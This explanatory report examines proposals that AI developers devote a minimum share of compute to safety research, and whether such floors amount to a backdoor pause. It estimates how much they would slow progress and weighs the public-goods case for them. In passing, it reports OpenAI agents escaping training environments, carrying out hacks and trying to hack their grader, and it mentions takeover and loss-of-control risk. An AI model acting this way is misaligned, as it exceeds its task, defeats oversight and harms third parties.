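# Safety research floors and the charge that they are a backdoor pause on AI

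## What is a safety research floor, and when would it be a backdoor pause?

A safety research floor is a rule or pledge that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer will devote at least a set share of its research budget or computing power to safety research, work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. The proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI promised something like a floor in July 2023. A group of prominent scientists asked for one that October, and people were still proposing new versions in November 2026.

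On its face, a floor is a budgeting rule. People argue about it because of what a developer may have to give up to meet it, which depends on how the developer uses its computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that divides a developer's compute into three uses. The first is capabilities research, which includes training stronger models and looking for better ways to build them. The second is safety research, which is meant to make those models less dangerous. The third is running models for customers, such as to answer their questions or write their code, which the industry calls external inference. The same chips can do all three jobs, so any share a developer adds to one has to come from another.

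Gan's scenario starts with a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumed, and real companies may use a larger share for research. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers.

### A share of what?

How much a safety research floor requires depends on whether it is set as a share of all compute or only of research compute. Gan's imaginary developer uses 5% of all its compute for safety research, which is 9% of its research compute because research takes 55% of the total. A floor of a third of research compute would require the developer to put about 18% of all its compute into safety. A floor of a quarter of all compute would require more, even though a quarter is the smaller fraction. The gap between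 the two floors is narrower at a company that uses less of its compute to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research takes 64% of compute and other research 4%, so a third of research compute would be nearly 23% of the total.

Measuring safety research by money or staff gives different results again. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the company's warning that the compute share does not directly measure the effort a company puts into safety, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. The point is sound, though Anthropic has an interest in making it. A team of forty people studying a model's inner workings on a modest number of chips would count for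 very little under a compute floor, but for quite a lot under a floor on salaries.

The scientists who asked for one third defined safety research broadly. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists work on overseeing AI systems and keeping them honest, on how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and on understanding how they reach decisions. It also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse, and methods to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations AI will affect. The one third was to cover "ethical use" as well as safety.

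People who want to limit capabilities research define safety research much more narrowly. A lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a better way of catching a model's mistakes makes the model safer and also makes it a more useful product. Dean and Larsen would count all such mixed work as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also count doubtful cases as capabilities, because they expect companies to relabel projects once a label has consequences. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. A company could meet a floor under the scientists' list and fall short of it under these stricter rules without changing a single project.

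Monitoring software watches models at work and flags bad behaviour. Paying for it is clearly safety spending, but whether it counts as research is much less clear, and Dean and Larsen give monitoring its own category. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a floor counted monitoring, a developer could cover a good part of its obligation with running costs and start no new research.

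*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to avoid the need to define safety research. It proposes that the US government set a minimum share of compute for safety (it suggests 5% at first, and perhaps 25% later) and require developers to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay for all of the work while its competitors benefited from it. Outside auditors with deep access to the company would check compliance.

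A safety research floor differs from a voluntary pledge in that it is enforced. A company that pledges a share of its resources can count that share however it likes, but if a regulator requires the share, someone has to check the company's records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would have to verify both that the compute they can see is being used as the company says and that there is no other compute they cannot see. He is writing about rules that slow AI development, but a safety floor has the same weakness, because nobody can check what percentage of a company's compute goes to safety without knowing the total.

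Some companies have taken small steps towards this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Disclosing these figures doesn't set a minimum, but it would make it possible to check whether a company met one.

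### The proposals so far

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company pledged the project 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over the following four years. This meant a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by that summer, not of whatever it would own later. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's stock is 1.25% of its stock four years later. Many people thought the pledge was larger. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, described it as 20% of OpenAI's compute resources.

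Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to one of these sources, nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

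Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In a later letter, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of its secured compute to safety work across the whole company over several years, never to one team, and that it was still honouring that commitment. Both accounts of the numbers could be true, since a team can be short of compute even when the company-wide total is adequate. But OpenAI's later description of the promise conflicts with its original wording, which tied the compute to the task it was giving the new team. Outsiders could not settle the matter because there was no agreed method of counting.

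The best-known call for a floor came on 24 October 2023, three months after OpenAI's announcement and the week before an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other experts published a policy paper saying that companies and governments should spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a Nobel laureate, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*. VentureBeat reported that the paper also called for registration of models, legal liability for developers, and government powers to license some AI development and to pause it if worrying capabilities appeared.

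The revised version that *Science* published in May 2024 kept the one-third figure. Bengio and colleagues now addressed the recommendation to "major tech companies and public funders" and described the amount as comparable to what these bodies spend on capabilities. That description is slightly odd, since a third for safety could leave two thirds for everything else. They gave no calculation for the figure, but argued that safety was neglected, citing an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with it. A share of publications isn't a share of a budget, but the estimate gives an idea of how large a change they had in mind. In a separate part of the paper, they said governments must be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist.

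Both of these date from when the leading models were far weaker and few people inside the companies spoke of slowing down. A more recent proposal, for a floor tied to capability, comes from a much less prominent source, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In a short post on 19 November 2026, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls for developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as models improve beyond that. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. If developers don't make these commitments voluntarily, ptd wants governments to press them to do so.

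ptd explains where both numbers come from, which is more than most people who propose a floor have done. The 25% is borrowed from nuclear power. Safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs, at the lower bound, and ptd picks the midpoint. The 205 rests on a comparison of disasters:

- The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl, did about $700 billion of damage.
- The most damaging AI attack so far, in ptd's judgement, is a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.
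- Five points on the index used to correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it. ptd assumes that five points also double the danger.

On these figures, Chernobyl cost about 117 to 233 times as much as the hack. That is roughly seven to eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, so an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would score between 203 and 208. The threshold of 205 falls inside that range.

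The arithmetic is fine, but the premises are weak. The nuclear figure is the cost of building safety into a plant, which doesn't indicate how much research an unsolved problem needs. There is also little reason to think that the dollar damage from AI misuse doubles whenever models can handle tasks twice as long. ptd concedes that this assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and also calls the floor obviously insufficient, since one forecast puts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything at a score of 210, only five points higher. The 25% is best read as an opening bid that ptd hopes companies might accept and that could set a precedent for a later pause. The proposal has had little attention, and the post had four points and one comment.

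None of these floors is law. OpenAI made a voluntary pledge, Bengio and colleagues and ptd made requests, and the AI Futures Project has drafted an idea that a government could adopt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out five principles for AI legislation in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists their headings as risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems), and pacing. None of the headings includes a share of spending for safety, though a speed limit could in principle take that form. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by reporting their compute shares in the safety frameworks they already publish under SB 53, a Californian law. This would not settle what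 the minimum should be.

### Pause, pacing and backdoor pause

A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause imposed by law or agreement is a moratorium. Pacing is a broader term, which Lifland defines as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of capability. It can happen while research continues.

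A compute rule can slow AI development or pause it, depending on the percentage it sets. The AI Futures Project points out that requiring companies to spend 100% of their compute on customers would amount to a pause, because nothing would be left for training. A lower percentage would be pacing rather than a pause, and a low enough one would not constrain companies at all. A safety floor can be raised or lowered in the same way, which is why a suspicious reader might wonder how high a modest floor will eventually go.

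A backdoor pause, as opponents use the idea, is a measure that slows AI substantially, whose backers want it to do so, and which they present as something else. That definition contains three tests:

1. **Effect.** Would the measure slow AI substantially?
2. **Intention.** Do its backers want it to?
3. **Concealment.** Do they hide that they want it to?

People who make the accusation tend to treat effect, intention and concealment as a single test, but a measure can satisfy one and not the others. Suppose a legislator sets a floor because safety research looks underfunded, and a developer meets it by cutting capabilities research. More capable models then arrive later, but the legislator didn't intend to slow AI and so had nothing to conceal. In the opposite case, a campaigner who secretly hopes to stop AI proposes a floor of 5% to a company that already spends 5%. The motive is hidden,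 but the company carries on as before.

The test of effect also depends on where the extra safety compute comes from, which most proposals don't specify. In Gan's model, a developer that takes it from serving customers reaches every level of capability on the same date as before. If it takes the same amount from capabilities research, it reaches each level later. So a proposal that only demands 25% for safety doesn't settle whether the floor slows AI.

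Intention is harder to establish, partly because a floor's backers may want different things from it. One signatory of the one-third call may have wanted more research grants and another a slower race, and the text they both signed doesn't show who wanted what. Concealment is easier to check in some cases, because some backers have published their views on slowing or halting AI. Bengio and colleagues asked for powers to halt development in the same paper in which they asked for a third of research budgets. The AI Futures Project puts its floor inside a plan that it openly calls pacing. ptd's post mentions a future pause near the top.

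Views within the companies have changed too. Amodei (2026) argues for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In 2023 an opponent could reasonably suspect that some supporters of safety spending secretly wanted a slowdown. The charge is harder to bring against people who now openly ask for one, though it might still fit a particular bill or backer.

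Supporters of a safety research floor call it a prudent investment, the kind of spending on safety that any dangerous industry should expect to make. Some pause advocates, who openly want to halt frontier development for a time, treat it as a step towards that halt. Opponents of regulation suspect that such safety proposals are a way to slow AI without admitting it.

Most of the attacks people quote in this debate target AI safety proposals in general, and very few mention a floor. The response to the 2023 paper is typical. VentureBeat contrasted it with the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, that the risks did not call for such urgent measures, and Insurance Journal reported that some companies objected to compliance costs and legal liability. Neither objection concerned spending a third of a research budget on safety. Shapira's article is rare in criticizing a compute pledge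 by name, and he argued that OpenAI should pause instead.

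## How much would a floor slow AI progress?

A safety research floor slows AI only if it takes compute away from capabilities research. The amount it takes depends on the design of the rule and on the company. A rule that 25% of all compute must go to safety would delay a developer by about four months if the developer cut capabilities research to comply, and not at all if it bought extra chips instead. If a government also required most compute to serve customers, the delay would be more than two years.

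These figures come from a rough calculation about one imaginary company. Dean and Larsen invented it to show what a public disclosure of compute use might look like, and its numbers aren't any real developer's data. The company divides its compute like this:

- 64% goes to capabilities research.
- 19% serves customers.
- 4% goes to research that does little or nothing for capabilities, such as safety research.
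- 4% runs safeguards, which check for misuse.
- 7% is idle, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work.

The list adds up to 98%. The missing 2% appears to be customer traffic that the company later trains its models on, since Dean and Larsen elsewhere give 66% as the total for capabilities.

The company in the example puts a realistic share of its research compute into work other than capabilities, about 6% (4 parts out of 68). Gan cites an Anthropic estimate that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, though that estimate relies on best-effort labels.

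### Four versions of the rule

A floor of one third of research compute would be almost 23% of all compute at this company. Safety research already gets 4%, if all non-capabilities research counts as safety, so it would need nearly 19 percentage points more. If the company took all of that from capabilities research, the capabilities share would fall from 64% of all compute to about 45%.

A floor of 25% of all compute is slightly stricter for this company. Safety needs another 21 points, and capabilities research falls to 43%.

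The company could also meet the 25% floor without cutting any existing project, by buying more chips for safety research. It would have to buy more than 21% extra, because the floor is a share of the total, which grows with every purchase. For each 100 units of compute it has now, it would need 28 more, giving safety 32 units out of 128. Capabilities research would keep its 64 units and could train the same models as before, though its share would drop to 50%.

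The option that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 is far harsher because it also sets a minimum for serving customers. Companies would have to use 70% of their compute to serve external customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and the AI systems that help with the work. Any idle machines would reduce that share further.

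### From compute to months

A cut in compute can be turned into a delay by asking how long the company needs to grow back to where it was. If its compute multiplies by *g* each year, the answer is:

delay in years = ln(old ÷ new) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here "old" and "new" are the amounts of capabilities compute before and after the rule, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the 25% floor, 64 ÷ 43 is 1.49, and its logarithm is 0.40. If compute triples every year, dividing 0.40 by ln(3), or 1.10, gives 0.36 years, a little over four months.

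Tripling is an assumption, and growth rates differ between companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. Gan reports that Anthropic's spending on compute rose fourfold between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, although spending doesn't directly measure chips. The table shows the delay at each of these rates.

| Rule | Capabilities research | Compute grows 2.2× a year | Compute grows 3× a year | Compute grows 4× a year |
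|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of research compute, taken from capabilities | 64% → 45% | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 25% of all compute, taken from capabilities | 64% → 43% | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 25% of all compute, met with extra chips | same amount as before | none | none | none |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 64% → 5% | 3.2 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

The zeros in the table hold only if the company would not otherwise have bought the extra chips. A company whose compute triples every year adds 28% in under three months anyway, and most of that growth would have gone to capabilities research. If the company met the floor out of growth it had already planned, it would fall 2.7 months behind its old schedule.

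Low floors would barely slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project considers its starting minimum of 5% harmless even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. For the imaginary company, raising safety's share of compute from 4% to 5% causes a delay of about five days. A safety floor would have to reach about 47% of all compute to cause a full year's delay by itself.

The same floor delays AI more when another rule has already cut capabilities research, because the formula depends on the ratio between the old and new shares of capabilities research. The 70% minimum for customers would cut that share to 26% at most, a delay of about ten months. Raising safety from 4% to 25% would then cut capabilities from 26% to 5%, adding another eighteen months. Without the customer minimum, the same 21-point increase in safety would add only four months. An opponent judging whether a modest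 floor will slow AI therefore has to look at the rest of the bill.

### Does capability follow compute?

All of this assumes that a company's capabilities follow the compute it currently gives to capabilities research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides some evidence for that. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

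In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute, and improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows in step with the compute for experiments. The growth of time horizons is then proportional to the growth of compute, so halving one halves the other. A floor cuts the level of compute once but doesn't change its growth rate. In a model of this kind, the resulting delay eventually equals the time the company's compute takes to grow back, which is what the simple formula calculates.

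Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, the plot of time horizon against compute was close to a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. A single shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive because it covers only two families.

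The assumption is weakest in the first months after a cut. A company that loses a third of its capabilities compute keeps its existing models and what it has learned, so it falls behind gradually. Gan's model accounts for this. Compute in the model doubles every six months, so the simple formula gives a six-month delay when the share for capabilities research is halved. Over the model's 18-month period, the delay is 4.1 months, and it would approach six only if the cut lasted much longer. For the 25% floor, which lowers the capabilities share from 64% to 43%, the same equation gives a delay of 2.3 months, compared with 3.4 from the simple formula. For the option with 70% for customers, it gives 17 months instead of 22. The figures in the table are therefore better read as the delay a lasting rule would build up to than as the delay in its first year.

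The assumption could also fail if compute stops limiting research. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so fast that progress speeds up even without more compute. If good ideas were the bottleneck and AI systems could supply them, a company might lose a third of its capabilities compute and barely slow down, as long as it kept enough to run those systems. The formula would then overstate the delay.

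A floor that is mild while compute grows quickly could become a serious restriction if growth slows. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the 25% floor would delay progress by almost a year instead of four months. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

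### How this compares with published estimates

Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capabilities research because they think slower progress would reduce the risk of AI taking over. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. By this they mean the period when AI research done by AI speeds up sharply. The simple formula gives 1.3 years for a cut from 64% to 15%. The two figures are reasonably close, given that both are rough and the formula tends to overestimate over short periods.

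Their proposal also shows how a rule written to slow AI differs from one written to fund safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has moved its compute, capabilities research drops to 19%, and most of the compute it gives up goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Safety and other non-capabilities research gets only 11%. A 25% floor would give safety more than double that share and still leave capabilities research with 43%. The company could then restore its old level of capabilities research with 28% more compute, while under the 15% cap it would need more than four times its current compute.

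Estimates for other measures help show whether four months is a lot. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, looked at Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the later training run with better methods.

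Waiting periods slow progress more. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Those figures generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying, would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model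 already in use, which is only slightly behind.

A 25% floor that comes entirely out of capabilities research would therefore slow AI by about as much as Amodei's waiting period, which he openly presents as a speed limit. The comparison is loose, since the estimates use different methods and milestones. But backers of that floor would struggle to argue that its effect on speed was trivial, and it would be equally hard to call the floor a pause, because the companies would keep training better models throughout.

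The timing of the delay matters too. According to the AI Futures Project, holding capabilities research to a constant percentage causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when AI is more dangerous and could also help more with safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) similarly expect a compute cap to slow progress at once, and a rule that companies must do their research with older models to have more of its effect in the long term. A safety floor that takes compute from capabilities research would also act early, because it too works through compute.

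A temporary floor may also delay progress less than it seems to, because the company can move the compute it used for safety straight back to capabilities when the rule ends. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for international agreements, whose collapse could free a large stock of chips for capabilities work and produce very fast progress.

### Should customers or capabilities research pay?

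Gan built a model to work out whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. In it, a regulator wants to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI during that period, while limiting how much service customers can lose and not letting any capability arrive more than 12 months late.

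If the compute comes from customers, they lose service but AI progress isn't delayed. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, which reduces the danger. But the company also spends longer at each level, and some of the danger builds up month by month. Customers also lose out, because they wait longer for better models. Gan compares the two sources by how much danger each removes per unit of service customers lose.

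The comparison depends on whether customers can use the chips that capabilities research no longer needs once the 18 months are over. If they can use them immediately, a late finish deprives customers of a lot of compute, and they do better to give up some for safety during the period. If the chips can't be switched over, perhaps because the company built them into data centres that suit training, a late finish deprives customers of little. Gan calculates that the safety compute is better taken from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of all compute after the period ends. If they can use less, capabilities research should give up some compute as well.

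That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises above 100% if customers' benefit from extra compute levels off faster than Gan assumes, and the extra safety compute should then come from capabilities research however much compute customers can use. The same happens if capabilities research already takes more than 64% of compute, because losing each percentage point then delays it less. The company in Dean and Larsen's example is almost exactly at 64%. Anthropic spends at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, so it appears to be above 64%, and Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

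In the model, a company can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe without any delay by moving compute from customers to safety work. With no change in policy, the scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Moving that compute at a constant rate raises safety's share from 5% to almost 15% and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the company does most of the safety work early, when its models are weaker and its customers lose less by giving up compute. In a scenario that starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe, doing the work early lowers it to 14%. In both scenarios, the best rule that could also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

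Gan took the 75% probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and added 25% as a lower case; neither is a forecast. The model also assumes that safety research works well. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause would cut the danger from 75% to 40%, and the benefit of extra safety compute follows partly from that choice. The main results assume that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one version where it continues, a constant rule with the same limit on lost service leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%. The model also includes only one company and uses the 12-month limit to stand in for its rivals.

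The model does show that a regulator can get more safety compute without slowing progress, at least at a company with enough customers. The company in Gan's scenario gives customers 45% of its compute. It could meet a 25% floor by cutting their share to 25%, and by Gan's measure they would lose about a quarter of their service over the period. The company in Dean and Larsen's example couldn't do this, because its customers have 19% of its compute and the floor requires another 21 percentage points. Even if it stopped serving customers, it would have to buy chips or cut capabilities research.

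### Two things that could shrink the delay

Nobody knows how much developers would increase their total budgets in response to a floor, or how much of the safety work would also improve capabilities. Either could make the delay shorter than four months. If the imaginary company bought half of the extra compute it needed and took the rest from capabilities research, the 25% floor would delay it by about two months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work under its 25% minimum would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. On that assumption, the 25% floor would cause a delay of about three months if all the extra safety compute came from capabilities research, and the option with 70% for customers would cause a delay of 1.7 years instead of 2.3. The 5% is a guess, and the real figure would depend on what companies managed to count as safety. How much safety work helps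 capabilities also matters for choosing the rule. Gan tested 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works and found that a regulator who had to fix the shares in advance lost little by not knowing which set was right, except where safety work also advanced capabilities.

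## Why do some people call a floor a prudent investment?

People who call a safety research floor a prudent investment think AI companies would gain from the spending even if nobody wanted AI to slow down. Their argument resembles the usual economic case for funding basic research. It has four premises:

1. Safety research benefits companies that didn't pay for it, because they can copy the results.
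2. Each company therefore spends less than would be best for all of them together, and one that spends more on its own falls behind.
3. A minimum that applies to every company removes the disadvantage of paying.
4. The spending pays for itself, because it protects the companies' products and their licence to operate, meaning the willingness of governments and the public to let them carry on.

Suppose five companies can each pay $100 million for a different safety project, and every project is worth $40 million to each of the five. A company that pays alone loses $60 million while its four rivals gain $40 million each, so no company pays. If a rule makes all five pay, each company spends $100 million and gets $200 million in benefits from the five projects, which leaves it $100 million better off.

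The gain disappears if the companies keep their results secret, because each would then spend $100 million for a benefit of $40 million. It also shrinks if they all work on the same problem. A floor that only sets a percentage doesn't prevent either outcome, so the investment case depends on something like the AI Futures Project's requirement to publish.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the spillover argument to frontier AI and finds that the industry does too little safety research, partly because the benefits spill over to others and partly because the costs are fixed and upfront. A race for market share makes this worse, since a company that fears for its survival will favour research that helps it win customers. Trout recommends compulsory insurance, not a floor, and works for a company that insures AI risks, though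 the company didn't fund the paper.

Some of the best support for these premises comes from an opponent of slowing down. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. If he is right, a company that held itself to a strict floor would be at a serious disadvantage. A 25% floor that came entirely out of capabilities research would set a typical developer back about four months, twice the lead Zuckerberg describes. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) applies the same reasoning to Meta, arguing that companies that commit to safety may fall behind if a major rival gains ground by putting speed before safeguards.

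Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees that rivals can adopt published safety methods, but he sees this as a reason to do the research. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly pushes others to match it. Some people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, safety work brings a company some private reward, and the second premise is weaker than it looks. But recruits are more likely to notice a company's public commitments than the quality of its research.

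The argument is also in some tension with itself, because if safety research makes products more profitable, companies already have a reason to pay for it and a floor adds little. Trout's distinction between product accidents, which harm a company's own customers, and other accidents helps resolve this. Customers can leave a company whose product fails them, so the market already discourages product accidents to some extent. It does much less to discourage a catastrophe that mostly harms other people. The threat of lawsuits is also limited, because a company can't pay out more than it has, so an accident that would bankrupt it costs it the same as one a hundred times worse.

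The investment case is strongest for research that prevents catastrophes and weakest for research that makes a chatbot more reliable. But a company could most easily meet a broadly defined floor with reliability work, which it would probably have done anyway.

The licence to operate doesn't have this problem, because the companies share it. Trout describes the risk of an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Such an accident at one AI company would damage the reputation of them all, but no single company has enough reason to pay to protect the whole industry. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, reports that OpenAI models escaped their training environments that summer and carried out two hacks. The hacks raised alarm about AI agents, and momentum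 for regulating the industry grew after a former Anthropic researcher issued a public warning in September.

Even people who want AI to advance quickly can accept this reasoning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that the worst outcome for technology optimists is a crackdown close to nationalisation, and that governments are most likely to attempt one if AI moves too fast for them to cope. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht and Rao defend a slower pace rather than a research floor, but the logic is the same: the industry accepts a small burden now to avoid a much larger one later.

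### Could public grants do the same job?

If safety research is a public good, somebody should pay for more of it, but not necessarily the companies. Governments usually deal with this kind of problem by funding the research themselves. Grants would avoid several of a floor's difficulties, because researchers could publish everything, a funding body could stop teams from duplicating projects, and nobody would have to audit a company's computers. The scientists who asked for one third of research budgets addressed public funders as well as companies.

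A government that wanted the companies to pay could charge them a levy and spend the proceeds on grants. Every company would contribute, so paying would not put any of them at a disadvantage. Trout also lists tax incentives among the alternatives other scholars have proposed, and favours having governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that the developers owned together. This could pool money much as a levy would. Insurers sometimes fund safety research because they pay for the accidents, and one that covered every major developer would keep most of the benefit of that research.

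The case for a floor therefore depends on work that outsiders can't do. Some safety research needs access to models that a company hasn't released, or to the way it trains them. A well-funded university team could study last year's model in detail but couldn't examine the one in training. The company also has to put the findings into practice, and funding outside researchers doesn't make it do so. These are good reasons to do some of the research inside the companies, but they don't show that 25% is the right amount, or that a government couldn't get much of the benefit by giving grant-funded researchers access.

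According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Amodei wrote in another essay that governments should intervene as surgically as possible, and only to address market failures such as collective action problems. Underfunded safety research is such a failure, but grants or a levy would address it at least as surgically as a floor.

Grants for safety research don't take any of a company's compute, so they don't slow AI directly. Someone who only wants more safety research should be happy with grants if they produce as much useful work as a floor would. A supporter of floors who rejects grants and insists that the compute come out of capabilities research needs another reason, such as wanting to slow AI.

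### Why Amodei says investment is no longer enough

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September 2026, the same day as Nolan's (2026) report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always put a substantial part of its effort into studying and reducing AI's risks. Over the previous few months, he had become convinced that the risks now required "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement".

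Amodei gives two reasons. One is that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

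More money for safety research may help at least as much as more time. Suppose a company gives safety 4% of its compute, triples its compute every year and is two years from building dangerous AI. A 25% floor would make the total compute spent on safety before then about six times as large, while delaying the dangerous AI by a year and keeping the share at 4% would make it about three times as large. If the total were all that mattered, the floor would do more good than the delay.

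Amodei's view is more plausible if researchers often have to finish one experiment before designing the next, or if they need to study models that don't exist yet. Extra chips then help less and less, and extra time helps more. He says the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work.

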